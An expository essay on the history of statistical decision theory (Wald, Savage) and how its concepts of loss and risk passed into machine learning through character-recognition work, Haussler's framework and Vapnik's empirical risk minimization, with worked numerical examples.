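# Loss functions and risk minimization: what machine learning kept of decision theory, and whether trained networks are decision-theoretic agents

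## Wald's theory of decisions from data

Statistical decision theory, which the mathematician Abraham Wald built between 1939 and 1950, treats the use of data as a choice among actions whose results depend on facts the chooser does not know. Machine learning, the field in which computers derive their behaviour from examples, later adopted two of its central concepts: the loss function, which gives a number for how bad an action or prediction turns out to be, and risk, which is expected loss. Engineers now train most AI systems by lowering an average loss over many examples. The shared vocabulary raises the question of whether a system trained this way is itself a decision maker of the kind decision theorists describe, with beliefs about the world and preferences over what happens in it. The answer matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because a system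 with its own preferences could act on them when its designers wanted something else.

Wald came from Klausenburg (now Cluj, Romania) and began as a geometer in Vienna. He lost his post there after Austria came under Nazi rule in 1938, and emigrated to the United States. Statisticians then had separate theories for testing a hypothesis and for estimating an unknown quantity. According to the history-of-mathematics site MacTutor, Wald was the first to treat both formally as decisions under uncertainty, in a 1939 paper. Schneeweiss (2005) notes in *Abraham Wald* that this paper already contained the main concepts of the later theory, though not always under their later names.

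Wald's work became more practical during the war. In 1943 a US Navy captain complained that tests of naval shells used thousands of rounds when an experienced officer could often tell the result after a few hundred. Wald responded with a test that lets the experimenter stop as soon as there is enough evidence. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, sees in this episode an economic way of thinking about statistics, in which both data and errors have costs. Ronald Fisher, the most prominent statistician of the day, opposed bringing such costs into scientific inference. Wald made them central to his theory, which he set out in *Statistical Decision Functions* in 1950, the year he died in an air crash in India.

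### The decision problem

An operator must decide whether to run or stop a machine that may be sound or faulty. The machine's condition is the state of nature, the unknown fact on which the result of an action depends. A loss function L(s, a) measures how bad action a is in state s. The loss is 1 for stopping a sound machine, because production is lost, and 10 for running a faulty one, because that causes damage. Running a sound machine and stopping a faulty one both have a loss of 0.

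Wald called the loss function a "weight function" because it weighs the possible errors against one another. Wald (1942), in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, a set of lectures from 1941, gave it the value zero for a correct decision and a positive value for any error. He wrote that how large to make the positive values is "not a mathematical nor statistical" question. It depends on the decision-maker's purposes, and in industrial production the values are often expressed in money. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, also considered a simpler version that assigns 1 to every wrong decision. Risk then equals the probability of error, and an operator who used this version would count a needless stop and a wrecked machine as equally bad.

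The operator also has data from an alarm, which sounds with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.1 if it is not. Wald assumed that the decision maker knows these probabilities and that the only unknown is the true state. A decision rule is a function δ from observed data to an action, fixed before the data are observed. With one alarm and two actions, there are four such rules: always run, always stop, follow the alarm (stop if it sounds, run if it is silent), and oppose the alarm (run if it sounds, stop if it is silent).

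The same scheme covers very different problems. Nikulin notes in *Decision function* that a rule for estimating an unknown quantity is also a decision rule, where the action is the number the statistician announces. In an example from Wald's lectures, a manufacturer must judge from a sample whether a product's quality lies below, between or above two limits. This problem is neither a test of one hypothesis nor an estimate, so the older theories did not cover it.

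To compare rules, Wald took the average loss that a rule would bring over all the data that might turn up, separately for each state. This average is the rule's risk:

R(s, δ) = Σₓ P(x | s) · L(s, δ(x))

Here x ranges over the possible data and P(x | s) is the probability of x in state s. If the machine is sound and the operator follows the alarm, a false alarm occurs with probability 0.1 and leads to a loss of 1, so the risk is 0.1. If the machine is faulty, the alarm stays silent with probability 0.2 and the operator loses 10, so the risk is 2. The risk of a rule in Wald's sense is therefore a function of the state. In this example each rule has two risks, one for each state, and no rule has the lowest risk in both.

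| Rule | Risk if sound | Risk if faulty | Larger of the two | Expected loss if the chance of a fault is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Always stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Follow the alarm | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 0.195 |
| Oppose the alarm | 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 1.255 |
| Random mixture of "always stop" and "follow the alarm" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

### Choosing among rules

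In the table, following the alarm has a lower risk than opposing it whether the machine is sound (0.1 against 0.9) or faulty (2 against 8), so nobody who cares about these losses has a reason to oppose the alarm. In general, a rule dominates another if its risk is at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Wald's "first principle" was to choose an admissible rule, and he thought that hardly any argument could count against it. The principle also rules out ignoring the alarm and tossing a fair coin, because the coin's risks of 0.5 and 5 are both higher than those of following the alarm.

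Three of the four plain rules are admissible. Always running is best if the machine is sound, always stopping is best if it is faulty, and following the alarm falls between them in both cases. Admissibility doesn't determine which of the three to use, so the decision maker needs another criterion.

Suppose first that the operator can assign probabilities to the states before hearing the alarm, perhaps from the record of similar machines. Statisticians call these probabilities a prior. A Bayes decision rule is the rule with the lowest expected loss under a given prior. With a 5% chance of a fault, following the alarm has an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195, compared with 0.5 for always running and 0.95 for always stopping. The exact prior matters little here, because following the alarm is the Bayes rule for any chance of a fault between about 1.2% and 31%. Below that range the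 Bayes rule is to always run the machine, and above it to always stop.

The operator can reach the same rule by waiting for the data and then updating the prior. After an alarm, the probability of a fault rises from 5% to about 30%, so running has an expected loss of about 3 and stopping has an expected loss of 0.7. After silence, the probability falls to about 1.2%, and running has the lower expected loss. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, explains that the two procedures generally agree if some regularity conditions hold and the choice of rules is unrestricted.

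Wald granted that a Bayes rule would be very reasonable for someone with a prior, but he doubted that one can meaningfully construct a function that expresses a person's degrees of belief. He used priors mostly as a mathematical device, above all in his complete class theorem, which relates admissible rules to Bayes rules. For a decision maker without a prior, he proposed the minimax criterion, which selects the rule whose largest risk over all states is smallest.

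Among the plain rules, always stopping has the smallest worst-case risk, 1. The operator can lower this by choosing between two rules at random, using "always stop" with probability q and "follow the alarm" otherwise. The risk is then 0.1 + 0.9q for a sound machine and 2(1 − q) for a faulty one. As q grows, the first risk rises and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens at q = 19/29, about 0.66, where both risks are about 0.69. The operator then stops at every alarm and about two times in three when the alarm is silent.

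Wald considered equal risk in every state an advantage, because the decision maker then knows the exact risk without knowing the state. But if the chance of a fault really is 5%, the minimax operator loses 0.69 on average, while the Bayes operator loses 0.195. Wald later defended the minimax criterion with an argument from game theory that, since Nature's choice of state is unknown, one may behave as if Nature were an opponent trying to do harm. In the machine problem, such an opponent would make a fault occur with probability 9/29, about 31%, the point at which stopping and following the alarm have the same expected loss. Schneeweiss gives the general result that, under suitable conditions, a minimax rule is the Bayes rule for the prior least favourable to the decision maker.

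Few statisticians shared this view of Nature. Robbins (1951), in *Book Reviews*, expected minimax rules to be "of little interest in statistics", since most people have at least vague feelings about which states are likely. His example was estimating an unknown success probability θ from N trials, where the risk is the average squared error. The minimax estimate has risk 1/[4(1 + √N)²] for every θ, while the ordinary estimate, the observed share of successes, has risk θ(1 − θ)/N. With 10,000 trials, the ordinary estimate's risk is at most 2% higher than the minimax estimate's when θ lies between about 0.43 and 0.57. Outside that interval its risk is lower, and over most of the range it is considerably lower.

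In his review of the 1950 book, the statistician Leonard Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group as Wald, raised a different objection. Suppose that a faulty machine needs a repair costing 5 whatever the operator does. The losses for a faulty machine become 15 for running and 5 for stopping, and the losses for a sound one stay the same. The worst case is now always the faulty machine. Any rule under which the operator sometimes runs a faulty machine has a risk above 5. Unless the alarm catches every fault, the minimax operator therefore always stops, however accurate the alarm is. Savage called the criterion "ultrapessimistic" for this reason. Manski reports that he thought it absurd that in some cases no amount of relevant evidence should change the decision.

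Savage's remedy was to judge a rule by its regret. The regret of a rule δ in state s is R(s, δ) − minₐ L(s, a), its risk minus the unavoidable loss, which is the loss of the best action in that state. The minimax-regret criterion picks the rule whose largest regret is smallest. The subtraction removes the repair bill of 5, so the operator again mixes stopping with following the alarm. In the original problem the best action has loss 0 in either state, so regret equals risk and the two criteria agree. Giocoli attributes the difficulty to Wald's failure to distinguish between the loss from a mistake and negative income.

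In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that removing an option minimax regret would not have selected can change which of the remaining options it selects. He considered this a very serious defect. Manski replies that the inconsistency does no harm by itself, because a rule that uniquely minimizes the largest regret is never dominated. There is no agreed resolution to this dispute or to the broader choice among Bayes, minimax and minimax regret.

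### What the theory demands of a decision maker

Wald's theory is normative: it concerns how a person ought to choose, whatever people in fact do. Its demands come to four.

1. The loss function states the decision maker's own costs.
2. The decision maker judges a rule in every state that he or she thinks possible, and over all the samples that might come up.
3. The decision maker rejects any rule that another rule dominates.
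4. The decision maker picks among the remaining rules by a stated criterion, such as lowest expected loss under a prior, minimax or minimax regret.

Wald's demand about costs separates his theory from the method of testing that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had developed shortly before. A statistician using their method favours one hypothesis and caps the probability of wrongly rejecting it, usually at 5%. If the favoured hypothesis is that the machine is sound, following the alarm breaks the cap, because a sound machine sets off the alarm 10% of the time. To respect the cap, the operator would have to ignore half of all alarms, which would raise the risk with a faulty machine from 2 to 6. The 5% convention does not account for one error costing ten times as much as the other.

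The difference also appears in medicine. Manski describes a 2016 comparison he made with Aleksey Tetenov of two ways to choose between treatments after a trial with 145 patients on each. In the worst state, a doctor who picks the treatment with the better record gives up 0.01 in the expected probability of success, while a doctor who relies on a conventional 5% test gives up 0.05.

Some Bayesians object to judging rules over all possible samples. James Berger, who wrote a standard textbook, found it "bizarre" to average over data that did not occur. On this view, once the alarm has sounded, what the operator would have done had it stayed silent is irrelevant. Manski answers that some decisions, such as how large a sample to collect or which alarm to install, are made before there are any data, and that conditioning on the data helps only a person with a credible prior. An operator who has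 such a prior takes the same action either way, because both procedures lead to the same rule.

A less familiar doubt is about judging rules by their average loss. When the machine is faulty, following the alarm brings no loss four times in five and a loss of 10 one time in five. Wald's risk treats this as equal to a certain loss of 2. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, see no compelling reason to look only at the mean. They propose that decision makers also consider other features of the distribution, such as the loss that a rule exceeds only one time in ten. They suspect that the habit of using means comes partly from the prestige of expected-utility theory, which Savage gave a new foundation four years after Wald's book.

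### Savage's axioms

Wald left open whether a decision maker has a prior. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage argued that a coherent person behaves as if they have one. He started with seven axioms about preferences between acts, where an act is anything that yields a definite consequence in each state, such as a bet on a horse race. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain the first three axioms with bets. The first requires that a person can rank any two acts and that the ranking is transitive, so whoever likes f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, likes f at least as much as h. The second requires that a consequence shared by two acts not affect the choice between them. A person who would rather win $100 if horse A wins than if horse B wins must keep that preference when both bets also pay $100 if horse C wins. The third requires that a person's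 ranking of consequences not depend on which state produces them. Given the first two axioms, the third is equivalent to Wald's requirement to reject dominated options.

Savage proved a representation theorem from the full set of axioms. If a person's preferences satisfy them, there is exactly one assignment of probabilities to the states, and a utility function measuring how much the person values each consequence, such that the person prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale. Decision theorists call someone who chooses this way an expected-utility maximizer. If loss is negative utility, the operator who satisfies Savage's axioms has a prior and uses a Bayes rule, so there is no separate choice to make among Wald's criteria. Savage meant this as a standard for people to check their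 own decisions against. Giocoli stresses that Savage did not mean it to describe how anyone behaves, and that his 1954 book kept minimax as a rule of thumb for when a person's probabilities are too vague to use.

How much the theorem establishes depends on its axioms. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original item and less money. The requirement that a person can rank every pair of options has weaker support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that many philosophers think a rational person may have no view on some comparisons, such as between teaching two more people to read and letting two more people live to sixty. Without a complete ranking, the axioms no longer imply a single prior and a single utility function.

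### Neural networks and gradient descent

Most machine learning systems today are neural networks. A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates in layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in an image or a code for each word in a text. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The results are the input to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and large networks have billions of them. Once engineers have fixed the arrangement of the layers, the parameters alone determine the output for each input. A network can therefore serve as a decision rule in Wald's sense. For example, the operator could feed it readings from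 the machine's sensors and stop the machine whenever the output exceeds some threshold.

Training searches for good values of the parameters. The engineers choose a loss function and collect examples, each with an input and, in the simplest case, the correct output. Starting from random parameters, the computer calculates the average loss on a batch of examples and its gradient, a list of the rates at which that average would change with each parameter. It then shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats with the next batch, often many thousands of times. Each step of this procedure, called gradient descent, changes the parameters θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the average loss and η, the learning rate, sets the step size.

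Suppose a network has a single parameter, w, and its output is w times the input. If the input is 2 and the correct output is 6, the squared-error loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16, so increasing w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, w moves to 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.64. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. With billions of parameters, the computer follows the same procedure. The aim is a low average loss on the training examples, which is known as empirical risk minimization, but the procedure is not guaranteed to reach the lowest loss the network could attain.

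## How loss and risk passed into machine learning

Wald's concepts reached machine learning through work on machines that read print. In the 1950s, banks and offices wanted to feed printed documents into their computers, so engineers began to build devices to recognize printed characters. Character recognition became the central problem of pattern recognition, a field whose methods later became much of machine learning. The engineers needed a criterion for comparing these devices, and some found one in Wald's 1950 book.

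### Chow's character reader

In 1957 C. K. Chow of Burroughs, an office-machine company, published a design for the best possible character reader under given conditions (reprinted in Agrawala 1977, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*). It was meant to read digits and a few symbols printed in magnetic ink. Each character produces an electrical signal as it passes the read head, and the machine records the signal's voltage at several points. Worn print and circuit noise distort the voltages, so the machine cannot always identify the character.

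Chow cited Wald and treated the task as a decision problem. The state of nature is the true character, and the data are the voltages. The machine can either name one of the possible characters or reject the reading as too ambiguous. A weight function, Wald's old name for the loss function, assigns a loss to each combination of true character and action, and Chow took it as "given in advance". He required only that naming the wrong character carry a larger loss than rejecting, and that rejecting carry a larger loss than naming the right one. The loss could be in dollars and could differ between mistakes. Chow noted that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. On a cheque, a clerk would probably notice a stray asterisk, while a nine would look like part of the amount.

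Chow also assumed that the designer knows how often each character occurs. He could therefore weight Wald's separate risks for the states by the frequencies p₁, p₂ and so on of the characters, and add them up:

R(δ) = Σᵢ pᵢ · R(i, δ)

Here R(i, δ) is the risk of the rule δ when the true character is i. Chow called the result the expected risk. It is a single number, so the designer can rank any two designs without choosing between Wald's criteria. The best design is the Bayes decision rule for the known frequencies.

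In Chow's hardware, one set of circuits would compute how probable the recorded voltages are for each possible character. A second set would multiply these probabilities by the frequencies and the weights to get a figure proportional to the expected loss of each action, and a last stage would pick the action with the lowest figure. If the bank's costs changed, only the second set of circuits would have to change.

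Chow's machine did not learn from examples. He took the frequencies and the probabilities of distortion as known, although he conceded that realistic estimates of the noise are usually hard to get. He also expected that the optimal machine would often be too expensive to build, and offered it as an ideal that engineers could use as a model for real ones.

### When every error costs the same

Chow's second design treats all misreadings as equally bad. The designer fixes the share of characters that the machine may reject and seeks the lowest error rate at that share. The method resembles Neyman and Pearson's tests, which cap the rate of one kind of error. Chow proved that the best machine finds the most probable character given the voltages, names it if its probability is at least some threshold β, and otherwise rejects it. Raising β increases rejections and reduces errors.

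The two designs coincide when the weight function has only three values: w_c for a correct reading, w_r for a rejection and w_m for any misreading. Suppose the most probable character has probability q. Naming it has an expected loss of q·w_c + (1 − q)·w_m, while rejecting has a loss of w_r. Naming is the better choice when q is greater than

β = (w_m − w_r) / (w_m − w_c)

With losses of 0, 1 and 10, the threshold is 0.9. Losses of 0, 5 and 50 give the same threshold, because only the proportions matter.

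An engineer who uses the second design sets a rejection rate and doesn't have to specify any costs. The second bank of circuits no longer contains the weights, only the frequencies and β. The choice of threshold still implies a cost, however. If a correct reading has zero cost, a threshold of 0.9 treats a misreading as ten times as bad as a rejection. If the machine must name every character, the implied cost of rejection disappears too, and the design simply minimizes the number of errors.

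A single threshold cannot account for some mistakes being worse than others. Suppose the loss is 1 for rejecting a character, 10 for reading a four as a nine and 3 for reading a four as an asterisk. If the voltages indicate a nine with probability 88% and a four with probability 12%, naming the nine has an expected loss of 1.2, so the machine should reject. If they indicate an asterisk with probability 88% and a four with probability 12%, naming the asterisk has an expected loss of 0.36, so the machine should name it. Chow's second design would have to treat both cases alike, because the most probable character has the same probability in both.

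William Highleyman of Bell Labs addressed the subject in a 1962 article on linear decision functions. According to Tucker's *A Study of Character Recognition Using Geometric Moments* (1974), Highleyman showed that Chow's threshold rule also minimizes expected loss if the loss is 0 for a correct reading, 1 for every error and a fixed amount for every rejection. With a rejection loss of 0.1, Chow's formula again gives a threshold of 0.9.

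Highleyman's own machine for hand-printed digits used a simpler standard and did learn from examples. It separated each pair of digits with a hyperplane, a flat boundary that divides a space of measurements as a straight line divides a page. Ten digits form 45 pairs, so the machine needed 45 hyperplanes. Highleyman (2017) recalled that each was found by adjusting its coefficients a little at a time to minimize the number of misidentified digits. He then tested the machine on the half of the samples he had kept back. It identified 73% of them correctly, too few for commercial use, and Bell Labs ended the project. The way each hyperplane was fitted was already empirical risk minimization, with a loss of 1 for every error. It required no frequencies, no model of the noise and no statement of how much a mistake would harm anyone.

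A decade later, Tucker's doctoral thesis at St Andrews reported that workers in pattern recognition had generally taken loss functions to be "simple" and so ignored them. He thought this was because loss functions are hard to analyse and depend on the particular problem. In one of his worked examples, two classes overlap and the loss from one kind of error may be up to 100 times the loss from the other, which he thought was about the largest ratio likely in character recognition. Depending on the losses, the best boundary could lie anywhere in a band half as wide as the distance between the centres of the two classes, so the losses determine how characters in that band are classified. In his own data, however, ignoring the losses did little harm, because the measurements usually favoured one letter so strongly that a small shift of the boundary made no practical difference.

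### Duda and Hart's defence of the Bayesian approach

In 1973 Richard Duda and Peter Hart published *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis*, a textbook that begins with Bayesian decision theory. They credited Chow as one of the first to apply the theory to pattern recognition. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Duda and Hart* (2014), they wrote that many statisticians avoid the Bayesian approach, partly because some decisions are made only once, so an average loss has no meaning, and partly because there may be no reasonable way to determine the prior. They replied that neither difficulty "seems to present a serious problem in typical pattern recognition applications". The blogger finds this reply rather casual, given how bitter the dispute among statisticians had been.

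The reply is a good one for a machine like Chow's. A cheque reader makes the same kind of decision millions of times, so its average loss is close to what the bank will lose per character. The bank can count how often each digit occurs, so the prior is a frequency, and using it does not commit anyone to Savage's axioms. Duda and Hart's defence does not cover a decision that nobody will repeat, or a machine that must work on documents unlike those its designers counted. Minimax was also of little use in a textbook that assumed a known prior.

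### Haussler's translation

David Haussler, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, made the fullest translation of Wald's terms into those of machine learning, in a paper he first circulated in 1989 and last revised in 1992. Machine learning theorists at the time relied on the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant had introduced in 1984. In this model, an unknown function labels each example 0 or 1, and the learner must find, with high probability, a function that is seldom wrong. Haussler reported that practitioners found this too narrow. They wanted to predict quantities and categories as well as yes-or-no labels, and they doubted that their data followed an exact function, since two patients with the same test results, for example, can have different diseases.

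Haussler turned to statistical decision theory for a more general model. In his framework, a learner receives training examples, each with an instance x, such as a patient's test results, and an outcome y, such as the patient's disease. A fixed probability distribution over these pairs generates the examples. The learner knows only that this distribution belongs to a given class, whose members Haussler described as the possible "states of nature". After training, the learner sees new instances from the same distribution and must choose an action a for each. The outcome then becomes known, and the learner suffers a loss l(y, a). Haussler assumed that the action does not affect the outcome.

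The learner chooses actions using a decision rule h, a function from instances to actions, which it picks from a fixed set H. With a neural network, for example, the input encodes the instance, the output represents the action, and H contains every function the network can compute as its parameters vary. The goal is to find the rule in H with the lowest expected loss.

| | Wald's machine operator | Haussler's learner |
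|---|---|---|
| State of nature | The machine's condition, sound or faulty | The distribution of instances and outcomes |
| Evidence about the case at hand | The alarm | The instance |
| Loss depends on | State and action | Outcome and action |
| Decision rule | A function from alarm to action | A function from instance to action, such as a network |
| Known beforehand | How often the alarm sounds in each state | A class of distributions that includes the true one |

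The terms look the same in both columns, but two have changed meaning, one of which is the state of nature. In the operator's problem, the alarm is the instance, the machine's condition is the outcome, and the state of nature in Haussler's sense is the 5% chance of a fault together with the reliability of the alarm. Following the alarm has an expected loss of 0.195 in that state. For Wald, this figure depended on a prior that the operator might not have, whereas Haussler treats the 5% as a fact about the source of the examples, which the learner can estimate from them. If a log of 1,000 machines lists 50 faults, 10 of which the alarm missed, and 95 false alarms, the average loss from following the alarm is (10 × 10 + 95 × 1)/1,000, which is again 0.195.

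The other term is "decision rule". Using training examples to select a network is itself a decision. By Wald's definition, the examples are the data, the selected network is the action, and the training procedure is the decision rule. Haussler instead called the network the decision rule. This usage fits the idea of a network as something that decides, but it leaves no decision-theoretic term for the procedure that produced the network.

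Haussler's examples show how broadly the word "loss" had come to be used. In one, an instance is a horse race, an action is a bet, and the outcome is which horses finish in the first three places. The loss is the money lost on the bet, and it is negative when the bet makes money. The learner studies past races to find the betting strategy with the lowest average loss. This is a loss function in Wald's sense, because it measures the decision maker's own costs.

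In another example, a doctor diagnoses a disease from test results. A correct diagnosis has a loss of zero, and each kind of misdiagnosis has a positive loss that depends on how severe its consequences are. Here the loss measures harm to the patient. Haussler then derived Valiant's model as a special case in which every wrong answer has a loss of 1, so the expected loss is the probability of error. Chow and Highleyman had made the same simplification for printed characters.

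Haussler's third case keeps the doctor but changes what she does. She now gives probabilities, for example 55% for disease 1, 5% for disease 2 and 40% for no disease. Haussler counted this list of numbers as her action, and set the loss to

l(y, a) = −log P̂(y; a)

where P̂(y; a) is the probability she gave to the outcome that turned out to be true. With natural logarithms, her loss is about 0.6 if the patient has disease 1, 0.9 if the patient is healthy and 3.0 if the patient has disease 2. If her percentages match the true frequencies among patients with these results, her average loss is about 0.85. A doctor who reported 80%, 5% and 15% for the same patients would have an average loss of about 1.03. In general the expected loss is lowest when the reported probabilities are the true ones.

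This loss depends only on how much probability the doctor gave to the correct diagnosis. It does not measure money or harm, and it would be the same whether disease 2 were a cold or a fatal infection. The diagnostic loss, by contrast, depends on which mistake she makes. Suppose that missing disease 2 has a loss of 100 and any other mistake has a loss of 1. Diagnosing disease 1 then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 + 0.40 × 1 = 5.4, while diagnosing disease 2 has an expected loss of 0.95. The doctor should therefore act on disease 2, even though it is less likely, and she needs the 5% figure to see this. But the losses that settle the decision enter only when someone uses her probabilities to choose a treatment. In Haussler's framework both problems have actions, losses and an optimal decision rule, and the notation does not show which of them concerns anyone's interests.

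### Where empirical risk minimization came from

Three recent accounts trace the history of these ideas differently. In *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (2020), the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek emphasizes what pattern recognition borrowed from Wald. Mendon-Plasek writes that researchers adopted the loss function both to define learning and to compare machines that otherwise had no common measure. They urgently needed a way to make such comparisons. At the Stanford Research Institute, John Munson's group trained a machine to read hand-printed characters from 12 people, and it correctly identified 80% of the characters from four others. Munson warned that such figures depend heavily on how a group collects and prepares its data. His group's 80% and Highleyman's 73% therefore do not show which machine was better.

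Chow proposed expected risk as a way to judge the relative merit of recognition systems, which supports the part of this account about comparison. Chow's machine did not learn, so the paper gives less support to the part about learning, for which later work is better evidence. In 1962 Norman Abramson and David Braverman used decision theory to describe how a machine can learn the statistics of patterns from earlier observations. In 1971 the Soviet scientist Alexander Lerner told a conference that learning was no longer a mystery peculiar to living beings, and described it as the selection of a rule that minimizes "the empirical risk".

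Mendon-Plasek also reports that many engineers ignored the theory until the early 1970s. A builder whose machine read 99% of its characters correctly saw little reason to study theorems. Griffin, King and Tunis, in *A pattern identification system using linear decision functions*, credited Chow with stating recognition as a statistical decision problem. Chow's framework described what an ideal machine would do, but they set up their own reader for bank characters with a variant of the "adaptive training" that Frank Rosenblatt had devised for the perceptron, an early neural network.

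In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski call empirical risk minimization a direct descendant of older statistical techniques, including the method of moments and M-estimation. On this view, it is related to Wald's work but did not come from it. In the method of moments, a statistician estimates a feature of a population, such as its mean, by the same feature of a sample. In M-estimation, the statistician chooses the parameter value that minimizes an average over the sample. Both techniques use the sample in place of the population, and both rely on the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent observations approaches the expected value. Empirical risk minimization likewise uses the average loss on the training examples in place of the expected loss.

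The dates support Dominitz and Manski. The term M-estimation is from the 1960s, but its best-known instances predate Wald's theory. Astronomers were fitting curves by least squares, which minimizes the average squared error, in the early nineteenth century. Fisher had developed maximum likelihood, which selects the parameters that make the observed data most probable, by 1922. Haussler himself pointed out that minimizing the average log loss on a set of examples is the same as maximum likelihood. Engineers who train a network on log loss are therefore using a method from Fisher, who opposed the use of costs in inference, under a name that comes from Wald.

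Haussler's paper stated the learning problem in terms of actions, losses and decision rules, citing textbooks of statistical decision theory for this framework. Its theorems built on the work of the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis and the statistician David Pollard, who had studied when averages over a sample come close to their expected values for a whole set of functions at once. Their limit theorems gave a reason to expect that a low loss on the examples would carry over to new cases.

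The computer scientist Benjamin Recht argues more broadly in *The Irrational Decision* (2026) that a norm of rationality, on which decisions are a matter of statistical risk, was built into computing and spread with it. The technical documents support the claim that the norm was built into computing. Chow called a machine optimal if it minimized expected risk, Duda and Hart set the alternatives aside in a few lines, and Haussler applied one standard to bets, diagnoses and probability estimates alike. There is less evidence in them that the norm spread beyond engineering. Chow and Haussler set a standard for machines without telling people how to choose, and Duda and Hart limited their defence to typical applications in their field. Mendon-Plasek's history gives Recht more support, since it describes researchers who saw little difference between patterns in nature and patterns in society,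 and who hoped to classify unstable governments by the same methods as letters.

These accounts are compatible if Mendon-Plasek's is about a vocabulary and a standard for judging performance, Dominitz and Manski's is about a procedure and its justification, and Recht's is about a norm. They would conflict if the borrowed vocabulary implied that the procedure also came from Wald, but Highleyman's hyperplanes and Fisher's likelihood are evidence against that. Recht's claim that the norm of statistical risk spread is also in some tension with Dominitz and Manski's description of Wald's theory as remote from how machine learning researchers evaluate their methods today. But the norm that spread was to aim for a low average loss, and it did not include Wald's demand to compare rules across all states and samples.

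## What empirical risk minimization keeps of Wald and what it drops

Training lowers the average loss on examples engineers already have, but they want a low loss on new cases. The standard argument connecting the two comes from Vapnik.

### From risk to an average over examples

In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1991) divided a learning problem into three parts. A generator draws inputs x independently from a fixed, unknown distribution P(x). A supervisor responds to each input with an output y, drawn from a distribution P(y | x) that is also fixed and unknown. A learning machine can compute any function f(x, w) in some set, where w denotes the parameters. If the machine is a network that reads postcodes, the generator supplies the handwritten digits, and the supervisor is the clerk who labels them.

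The goal is the function with the lowest risk, the expected loss over everything the generator and supervisor might produce:

R(w) = ∫ L(y, f(x, w)) dP(x, y)

Nobody can compute this integral without knowing P. Vapnik therefore replaced it with the average over the n training examples:

E(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w))

Empirical risk minimization selects the w with the lowest E(w), on the assumption that its risk R(w) is close to the lowest in the set.

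Vapnik described L as the "loss or discrepancy" between the supervisor's response and the machine's. Wald's loss came from the decision maker's costs, but a discrepancy depends only on the two responses. If the clerk habitually labels a badly written 7 as a 1, the network lowers its loss by making the same mistake, and the formula has no term for the letters misdelivered as a result.

The law of large numbers doesn't by itself justify replacing R(w) with E(w). It applies to a function chosen before seeing the examples, whereas empirical risk minimization searches for the function that does best on them. Suppose the search covers 1,024 rules that each guess yes or no at random on ten examples. Each rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one rule has a perfect record. The search will select that rule, although its true error rate is 50%.

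The search is safe if the average is close to the risk for every function in the set at once. Vapnik's condition, called uniform convergence, is that for any ε > 0

Prob{ sup_w |R(w) − E(w)| > ε } → 0 as n → ∞

where sup_w is the largest gap over the whole set. It is easy to see why this is enough. If no gap exceeds ε, the average understates the selected function's risk by at most ε and overstates the best function's risk by at most ε, so the selected function is at most 2ε worse than the best. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved a converse: if uniform convergence fails, empirical risk minimization is not consistent, meaning that its risk need not approach the lowest in the set as examples accumulate. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, concluded that any study of the method's convergence must be a "worst case analysis", since it depends on the function with the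 most misleading average.

### Vapnik's bound

The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the set of functions is. For functions with yes-or-no outputs, Vapnik measured flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number h of inputs that the functions can label in all 2ʰ possible ways. Straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Flat boundaries in a space of d measurements have a VC dimension of d + 1.

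Vapnik's bound states that, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the examples, every function in the set satisfies

true error rate < training error rate + √{ [h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η] / n }

Suppose the machine operator draws a flat boundary between sound and faulty machines using nine sensor readings, so that h = 10. At 95% confidence (η = 0.05), the margin is about 0.26 with 1,000 examples and 0.094 with 10,000. If the boundary misclassifies 5% of the training examples, the operator can be confident that the true error rate is below 31% with 1,000 examples and below about 14% with 10,000. The calculation assumes nothing about the distribution of readings and faults, except that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as later cases.

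When n/h is small, even zero training error doesn't guarantee low error on new examples. Vapnik proposed structural risk minimization, which arranges the functions in nested sets of increasing capacity and selects the set with the lowest sum of training error and margin. One way to build such sets is to limit the size of a network's parameters. Engineers do this with weight decay, which adds a multiple of Σw² to the training loss. Vapnik reported results on digits from US Postal Service postcodes, with 9,709 for training and 2,007 for testing. A five-layer network trained by empirical risk minimization misread 5.1% of the test digits. Two methods based on structural risk minimization misread 4.1% and 3.95%, and a version that fits a separate predictor around each input misread 3.3%, compared with about 2.5% for people.

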